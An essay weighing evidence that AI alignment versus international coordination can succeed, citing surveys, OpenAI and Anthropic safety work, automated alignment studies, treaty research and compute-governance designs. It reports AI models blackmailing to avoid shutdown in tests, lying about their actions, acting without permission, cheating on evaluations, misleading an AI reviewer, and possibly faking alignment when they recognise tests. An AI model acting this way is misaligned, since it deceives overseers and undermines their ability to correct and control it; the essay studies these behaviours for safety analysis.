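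Field based the statements on the most common objections to arguments about AI risk in 42 interviews with AI experts, which Vael Gates had conducted in 2022. None of the nine statements is about treaties or the chances of coordination. This is weak evidence of what the experts thought of treaties, because the interviewers had asked them about the danger and not about the remedies. But it does suggest that much disagreement arises before people choose between coordination and alignment. Survey participants who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on the five-point scale. Those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8. Someone who believes a badly behaved AI can always be turned off will naturally see less need for a treaty, and perhaps less need for alignment research.

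Grace's accusation is aimed at alignment researchers, but Field's sample contains very few of them. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the respondents, and most came from one fellowship program in Cambridge. The averages he reports for them are all consistent with only seven respondents. The safety researchers mostly wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", which is a preference about timing, like the support for slowing down in the AE Studio survey.

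Field also summarizes older surveys, which mostly asked when AI would match human abilities and how likely a disaster was. In an AI Impacts survey of thousands of NeurIPS authors, about 40 percent gave AI progress more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. Field cautions that such results may be outdated after only a few years, because AI is advancing quickly and ChatGPT's release changed expectations.

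### Asking for the odds of both routes

Neither AE Studio's published results nor Field's nine statements include the same person's odds of success for both international coordination and technical alignment under the same assumptions. Without such estimates, surveys can show that many researchers doubt alignment is on track and that many would like development to slow down, but not how common the double standard is.

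Individual researchers sometimes give estimates that involve both coordination and technical work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7 percent if there were political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. He adds that the risk seems very "elastic" to how hard people try. But his figure assumes that the political will exists, so it is not an estimate of how likely coordination is. It also combines the effects of coordination and safety research.

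Even a survey that asked for both probabilities would need careful wording. One reader of a series of alignment polls on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his answers to some questions could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on what the terms meant. "On track to solve alignment" is also ambiguous. One respondent might imagine a method that works on the first AI systems to match human researchers, and another a guarantee that covers any superintelligence.

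A survey would reveal more by asking about something both routes need than by asking about their overall odds. Aschenbrenner's alignment plan may require a leading company to give up six months of progress in the middle of a race, and a treaty would require companies to give up at least as much. A survey could ask researchers how likely a company is to accept such a delay for its own safety research, and how likely it is to accept one under an agreement that also binds its rivals. An agreement might be harder to reach, but it would also reduce the fear of falling behind. Researchers who assume the delay will happen in the first case but think it naive to expect one in the second would have to explain why.

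## What counts as evidence that alignment can be solved in time?

A forecast that researchers will solve alignment in time needs a definition of success and a deadline. OpenAI set both in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In a footnote, it said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

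OpenAI admitted that the team might fail, but it was optimistic because some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at enormous scale. Optimists still offer much the same evidence: fixes that work on current models, measurements that show misbehavior falling, and AI systems that do alignment research. Some researchers also rely on theories about how training shapes an AI's aims. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so all of this evidence depends on assumptions about what will carry over to one.

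### What happened to the four-year target

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so the promise could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

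This is weak evidence about whether the technical problem is solvable, because the team never had the resources that its plan assumed. It is stronger evidence about whether a solution will come in time, because the company that set the deadline would not provide the resources it had promised. A forecast about alignment therefore has to include whether companies will fund the work. The original deadline is July 2027. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" from the models it is training now.

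### Fixes that work on current models

Leike, who moved to Anthropic, gives the best-known recent example in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about new models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and the resulting models cheated on coding tests and lied. Most of them would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers then made new training data to target this kind of behavior, and the rate in their tests has been "essentially 0" since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

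Others have drawn larger conclusions from results like this. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent even if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50 percent. One reason for the optimism is that models trained on human writing seem to understand human values fairly well. Another is that developers release many models in small steps, so they can learn from mistakes. Garriga-Alonso's version of this argument assumes that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

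Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". But his November 2025 post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. When people can read what a model did and see that it was wrong, they can change the training and try again. They cannot do this reliably when a system's work is too complicated for them to follow. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning or misbehaved openly.

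Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty that runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo program, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved mathematical problem. If alignment only means training away visible bad behavior, he thinks it is near the steam engine end and expects researchers to succeed. But he doesn't think the evidence rules out a problem as hard as Apollo. Current successes may be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. Suppose someone thinks a world where alignment is easy and one where it is hard are equally likely, and that today's fixes would work with probability 95 percent in the easy world and 80 percent in the hard one. Seeing the fixes work should raise their confidence in the easy world only from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. Anyone who thinks the fixes were much less likely to work in a hard world should raise their confidence more, and Leike's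 early nervousness suggests he did not take the fixes' success for granted.

OpenAI's experience with one model can support either side. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This is the cycle of mistakes and corrections that optimists describe, and it worked. But it depended on people noticing the failures and on the failures being small enough to recover from. Fixing a current model is no evidence that either condition will hold for a superintelligence.

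### Measured misbehavior

Leike's main evidence of progress is that newer models do better in Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system plays out a scenario and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike also says that OpenAI's and Google's models improved, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. He calls the method the best available but "very imperfect".

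Models may behave well because they can tell they are being tested. Leike says Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models to estimate this effect and found it was small compared with the overall improvement. For Opus 4.5, removing one set of training data made the model less aware of tests and less misaligned. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

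OpenAI had a contrary result in September 2026. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests showed that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

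GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at completing complex tasks and, as Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Jain said that OpenAI finds it difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted limits. So the persistence that makes a model useful may also make it overstep, and a new version can be less aligned than the last. Optimists can point out that OpenAI's tests detected the problem and that the company was willing to give up the launch.

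Neither the good trend nor the bad result extends to superintelligence, because both depend on tests that can reveal misbehavior. Hubinger says that models already show signs of getting better at recognizing tests. If that continues, we couldn't tell from a falling score alone whether models were behaving better or hiding more. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting problems to be especially likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they will then have many more ways to hide what they do. A trend measured only before that point could miss the change.

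### AI systems that do alignment research

Like Aschenbrenner, Leike wants AI systems to do the work of aligning superintelligence. He thinks people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He argues that people will be able to check the model's work because it is in their own field, and that if humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

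*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea so far. The researchers, who worked with Anthropic, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models. Each was narrowly defined. Sycophancy meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth, and deception meant stating, under pressure, something the model privately knew to be false. The others were jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The target models were small, with about two to seven billion parameters.

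For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

so a model that went from 40 percent to 70 percent would have closed half of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

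A "fix" in this study therefore means a measured reduction in a bad behavior, not necessarily its elimination, without serious damage to the abilities the researchers checked. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception. On sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 percent and 29 percent of the gap in two later comparisons that tested which parts of the system mattered.

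The improvements carried over to new settings. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behavior in nearly all the automated audits, where another AI tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. They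 estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in computing, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human participants.

In an early test closer to what Leike has in mind, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, made training data to help align an unfinished version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities. The gap between people and a superintelligence would be much larger.

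Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. None of the reported methods came from cheating, although the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that every failure in the study already had a benchmark, meaning someone had defined the bad behavior and a program could score it. If a dangerous behavior is new or rare, the agents have no such score to improve. The paper's title includes the qualifier "well-characterized", but the title of an Anthropic blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits it.

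Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this gap is the central problem. Some research tasks have answers that experts can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Others are "fuzzy", and human judgment is systematically wrong on some of these. The most important fuzzy task is the last one, estimating from all the evidence the chance that the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents could get this badly wrong even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards the agents for research that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

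They also worry about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it would pass all five about once in 3,000 tries. But if there is even a 5 percent chance that the system can recognize tests of this kind and behave well on all of them, its chance of passing all five is at least 5 percent, more than 150 times higher. AI agents with the same training would probably share blind spots, and could produce a large body of research that repeats the same mistake.

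Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year, and that automated alignment research is such a task. He argues that this does not have to block the plan, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and because good taste in choosing experiments matters less when agents can try many of them and people can sift the results. This is a reasonable answer for finding better methods, and Chen and colleagues' results support it. It is less convincing for the final judgment of whether a system is safe, because trying many times does not help if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

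Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour. They expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much longer. They worry that alignment would keep improving, but more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. Automation speeds up both kinds of research, and alignment will be solved in time only if alignment research gets enough of the benefit.

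### Theories of how training could go wrong

Only theory could provide direct evidence about systems nobody has built yet. No existing theory lets a developer tell from a training plan whether the result will be aligned. But researchers do make predictions from informal theories, and Hubinger has been unusually open about checking his.

In early 2024 he described three ways in which training might produce a badly misaligned model, and guessed how likely each was to be catastrophic. He gave a 5 to 10 percent chance to the first, that learning to predict text would be enough by itself. He has since lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent, because larger models have continued to act like predictors of text without aims of their own, as he and his coauthors predicted in 2023. He gave a 10 to 15 percent chance to another, that reinforcement learning would bring out a bad character the model had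 learned to imitate. Researchers have seen this happen, in forms that were easy to detect.

He gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 percent, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence. Enough of this training might create an agent with lasting goals, and most agents like that would have a reason to pretend to be aligned so that nobody changed them. Once an agent was pretending successfully, rewarding good results would no longer correct its goals. In November 2025 Hubinger said researchers had barely encountered this problem because developers had done little training of that kind.

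OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model came eight months later. It fits Hubinger's expectation that longer tasks would bring new failures, but OpenAI explains it by saying that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. That is quite different from an agent having hidden long-term goals. So the theory has passed one test, on text prediction, but its most worrying part remains untested.

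Hubinger does not conclude that alignment is hopeless. He wants research that would predict how training generalizes, and better ways to read a model's internal states. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned, but may not be better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. If he is right, researchers could still check a model's internal states after its behavior stops being a reliable guide. This hope is plausible, but it too needs testing on systems much stronger than today's.

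### The standard that developers use

The strictest standard in regular use elsewhere is the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and unexpected behavior. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished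 model.

OpenAI's practice has become stricter since then. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also keeps its most advanced training runs off the live internet and has its own strongest models try to break out. These precautions make sense because OpenAI does not assume that its alignment methods have worked. Around the start of December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of ability. For the first such level, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more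 capable than the people overseeing it.

Outside critics ask for much more. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said companies would need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. OpenAI's 2023 footnote about convincing the field also set a demanding test, and nobody has met it. Engadget, in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, quotes a 2026 company report that denied the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

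Researchers use a lenient standard for deciding what to work on. They consider a method worth years of effort if early experiments look promising, progress can be measured, and nobody has shown that the method must fail. Developers use a stricter standard for releasing a model: it should at least roughly meet the company's bar on alignment tests, and there should be other safeguards in case the tests missed something. Neither standard requires evidence that a method will still work on a system too capable for people to check.

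## What counts as evidence that governments and companies can coordinate?

Nobody has negotiated a halt to a technology as valuable as advanced AI, so the evidence that governments and companies could do it is indirect too. It comes from averages over many treaties, the histories of particular agreements, engineering studies of how inspectors might catch cheating, and what governments and AI companies did in 2026. Two people can argue about coordination without noticing that one is thinking of climate treaties and the other of nuclear inspections.

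### Averages over many treaties

The most discouraging figures come from a ten-year study led by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the team ended up analyzing 53 treaties.

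In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the treaties studied consistently achieved their aims in only one of six policy areas, trade and finance. They found no measurable effect on security, human rights, the environment, maritime matters or humanitarian crises, and a few signs of harm. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have worse human rights practices and more child labor afterward. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

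Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Small negotiating groups seemed to do better than large ones, and Poirier puts the favorable size at fewer than about five countries.

Given this evidence, a skeptic can reasonably start with low odds that a treaty halting AI development would work. It would be a security treaty, and security treaties as a group had no measurable effect. The results also count against any plan that lets inspectors report a violation but commits nobody to respond.

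These results don't show that treaties in general are useless, however. The study covered 53 treaties, about 0.02 percent of the roughly 250,000 in existence, and researchers had chosen to study those 53. An Earth.Org article, *3 reasons why environmental treaties consistently fail*, wrongly describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. The team also converted every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far a result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, so a weak result can mean either that a treaty did little or that researchers had too little data to tell.

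The team left out treaties between only two countries, such as the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, though an AI agreement might well begin that way. An average also hides exceptions. According to the same Earth.Org article, the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, phased out 98 percent of the substances that damage the ozone layer.

Studies found larger treaty effects at signing than after the treaty had become law. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiation itself may change how governments behave. If they are right, talks about AI could do some good before anyone agreed on a text. But the governments willing to sign may have been the ones that were already about to change.

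### Nuclear weapons

Both sides of the AI argument cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts nine today. More than 190 countries have signed the treaty, and only North Korea has withdrawn.

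It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. Countries that never wanted nuclear weapons lost nothing by joining, so the treaty may have attracted members that would have stayed without them anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

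The most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year and compared members with similar nonmembers. They estimated that the yearly chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. An unmeasured difference, such as a secret wish for the bomb, could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This weakens the claim by Yudkowsky's critic on LessWrong that the treaty stopped only countries that were not very motivated.

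The treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, have a mixed record. They helped expose secret work in Iran and North Korea. But in 1991 foreign troops, not the inspectors, found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency considers enough for a weapon. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The agency responded by looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and 133 countries have since accepted a stricter inspection agreement. It still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

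The nuclear inspection system survived a serious failure and improved. That is encouraging for AI only if the world could also survive inspectors missing one project. Nuclear inspectors had decades to learn, and a single Iraqi bomb would have been terrible but would not have ended the treaty or caused human extinction.

The treaty also required less of the leading powers than a halt would. It let five countries keep their weapons and required the others to do without. American and Soviet leaders cooperated on it partly because China's first test, in 1964, surprised them both. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems, while a halt would require them to stop too. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has now expired, and the Arms Control Association's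 *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* notes that Trump declined a Russian offer to respect its central limits for another year.

### Germ weapons, pandemics and cloning

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons in 1975 but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of its leading members, then ran the vast secret program that Yudkowsky's critic describes. This is strong evidence that a determined government can cheat for more than 15 years when nobody may inspect its laboratories. It doesn't show how long the program would have lasted under inspection.

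*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* looks at whether companies that make DNA to order should have to screen their customers' requests. It argues that the convention and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis, so governments would only have to clarify what the existing rules require. It expects consensus on new or expanded obligations to be difficult in the current political climate.

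Some people expect a frightening accident to make governments serious about AI. The pandemic agreement is a useful test of that hope because governments negotiated it just after COVID-19 had killed millions of people. During the talks, Hoffman wrote that his finding about enforcement was immediately relevant to them. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The United States had left the talks, and the remaining countries postponed the hardest issue, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex. The shared disaster was enough to produce an agreement, but it didn't settle who would pay and who would benefit.

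Grace's examples are mostly of restraint without a treaty. Her list of technologies that societies have held back includes nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. Human cloning and genetic modification interest her most, because many countries have barely pursued them, even though they had no explicit agreement and might have gained an advantage. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist after he edited the genes of babies.

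A skeptic can answer that these technologies offered little that a government badly wanted soon. A cloned child takes twenty years to grow up and would give no quick military advantage, whereas AI already earns its developers billions of dollars. Restraint was also uneven, with many countries turning against nuclear energy while others kept building reactors. Similarly uneven restraint on AI would not prevent a disaster that any one developer could cause, but it would slow development, which is mainly what Grace was arguing for. Her list is good evidence that societies sometimes give up valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that rivals would give up AI together.

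### Choosing the comparison

The odds someone gives that an American and Chinese limit on large AI training runs would hold depend on which treaties they compare it to. If they choose security treaties in general, they will expect no measurable effect. If they choose the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they may expect cheating to fall by more than 80 percent. If they choose the Biological Weapons Convention, they will expect at least one great power to cheat on a huge scale. Trade treaties have the best record of all, and they are also a defensible comparison, since the limit would work largely through controls on chip sales.

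Scott Alexander's idea of a control group helps here. Before looking at how past cases turned out, a person can list the features that seem to matter, such as how much a cheater would gain, whether others would notice in time, and whether they would respond. If Aschenbrenner is right that a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive, cheating on an AI agreement would gain more than cheating in most of these cases. Whether others would notice in time depends on verification. Alignment poses the same problem of comparison, since Hubinger's scale of difficulty runs from the steam engine to P versus NP. Someone who compares alignment to the steam engine and coordination to the climate treaties has chosen an easy case for alignment and a hard one for coordination.

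### What inspectors could count

An inspector walking through a data center cannot see whether the AI inside is dangerous, so most proposals rely on measuring computing power instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size. Their team includes a member of the campaign group PauseAI.

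They use two measures. FLOP is the total number of calculations in a training run, and FLOPS is the number that a cluster of chips can do each second. Proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS as a threshold for a cluster. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach the ceiling in

10²⁵ / 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth the size would take about 116 days. Real clusters run below full speed, but a patient cheat could still cross the line with a site much smaller than the ones that attract attention. Inspectors would therefore have to track total use over months as well as the size of buildings.

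Coordination would start with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so an international body could track the machines, check each factory's output and give every powerful chip an identifier. A registry would record each chip's owner, location and declared use, and auditors could compare these records with customs documents and data center logs. Cloud companies would check the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers. Governments can punish companies that do this carelessly, as the US Treasury did in 2024 when it fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its checks.

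The chips could also enforce limits themselves. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop or slow down after a set number of calculations until an authority renewed its license. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a well-funded government might tamper with it. A sealed unit that monitors everything the chip does would be more secure but would need several years of research.

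A developer could evade these methods by splitting a training run into pieces that each stay below the cap, unless inspectors could connect the pieces. Limits on how fast chips communicate were meant to make it impractical to train a model on scattered machines, but Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across distant machines with comparable results and about a hundredth of the communication previously needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect these limits to become steadily less useful, and recommend them only alongside controls on total computing power.

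No one disputes that better algorithms make a fixed ceiling on computing power less effective. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, for example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would do after three years what once took 8 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the ceiling whenever a model reaches an established level of performance with less computing power than before, but the panel would always be reacting to models that already exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that regulators control only specialized AI chips, but it notes that under this policy people will eventually be able to build some risky systems on ordinary hardware that nobody monitors.

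According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, an arms control agreement depends on detecting a significant violation, detecting it in time and responding to it. For uranium, inspectors know roughly what counts as significant, but nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI system. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their computing threshold an indirect proxy for risk. Their design addresses detection in detail, but they say it does not assume governments have the will to adopt it.

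This evidence is also at an earlier stage than the evidence for alignment methods, which researchers have at least tested on small models. Most of the verification proposals are designs that borrow from inspections in other fields. Governments could learn much more by having one team try to hide a training run while another looks for it.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

In late September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments agreed to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The plan includes a channel for the two governments to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make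 its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

Before the leaders met again, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described somewhat larger aims. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes the Chinese news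 agency's account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower version in 2024, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the same summit, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The leaders also met amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

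These talks are good evidence that the two rivals can discuss AI and announce a common principle while they compete, but neither government has offered to give up an advantage, so the talks are poor evidence that they could agree to a halt. Trump's speech is the most direct evidence available on whether the United States would join a restrictive treaty soon, and it is strong evidence that it would not. The speech is much less informative about 2029, when someone else will be president.

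Coordination among companies has gone a little further. On September 29, executives of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page voluntary agreement that commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. It also mentions a federal task force that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

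CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December 3 meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so the accord will soon provide better evidence than most promises do. But it asks companies to monitor their models, and a company could meet every deadline without slowing down. The accord also has no penalties, and oversight without enforcement had no detectable effect on treaties in Hoffman's data. The comparison with treaties is loose because companies answer to customers, courts and their own governments. Even so, the accord's success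 would be weak evidence of whether the same companies would accept a costly limit.

### The standard that skeptics use

Skeptics of coordination tend to apply a strict standard even when deciding what to work on. They think a treaty is worth years of work only if similar agreements have held between rivals with as much to gain from cheating, inspectors could catch a determined cheat in time, and the governments already seem willing to sign. Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout and the LessWrong critic's examples of Soviet and North Korean cheating both rely on parts of this standard.

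Skeptics of coordination require evidence that a treaty would hold against the most determined cheat before anyone has tried to negotiate it. Researchers settle for much less evidence when they choose alignment projects. A government about to close its own laboratories should ask for roughly as much as the skeptics do, since it could lose a great deal if a rival kept going.

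## What good reasons are there to expect more from alignment research?

A researcher who needs only promising experiments to start work on alignment, but wants proof before working on a treaty, may believe that technical problems are generally easier to solve than political ones. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defended this belief in the 1960s. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965 for a device that removes or eases a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes.

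In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people behave badly, so solving it means persuading many people to change. A technical problem involves "many fewer individual decisions". Weinberg wrote that organizing the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He preferred the intrauterine device to the contraceptive pill because a woman has to choose it only once, while the pill depends on her motivation every day.

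He acknowledged that such fixes tended to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into use takes social action. He thought technology would "never replace social engineering", but could give slower social change time to work. The roles are often reversed in the AI debate, where supporters of a halt want governments to give engineers more time.

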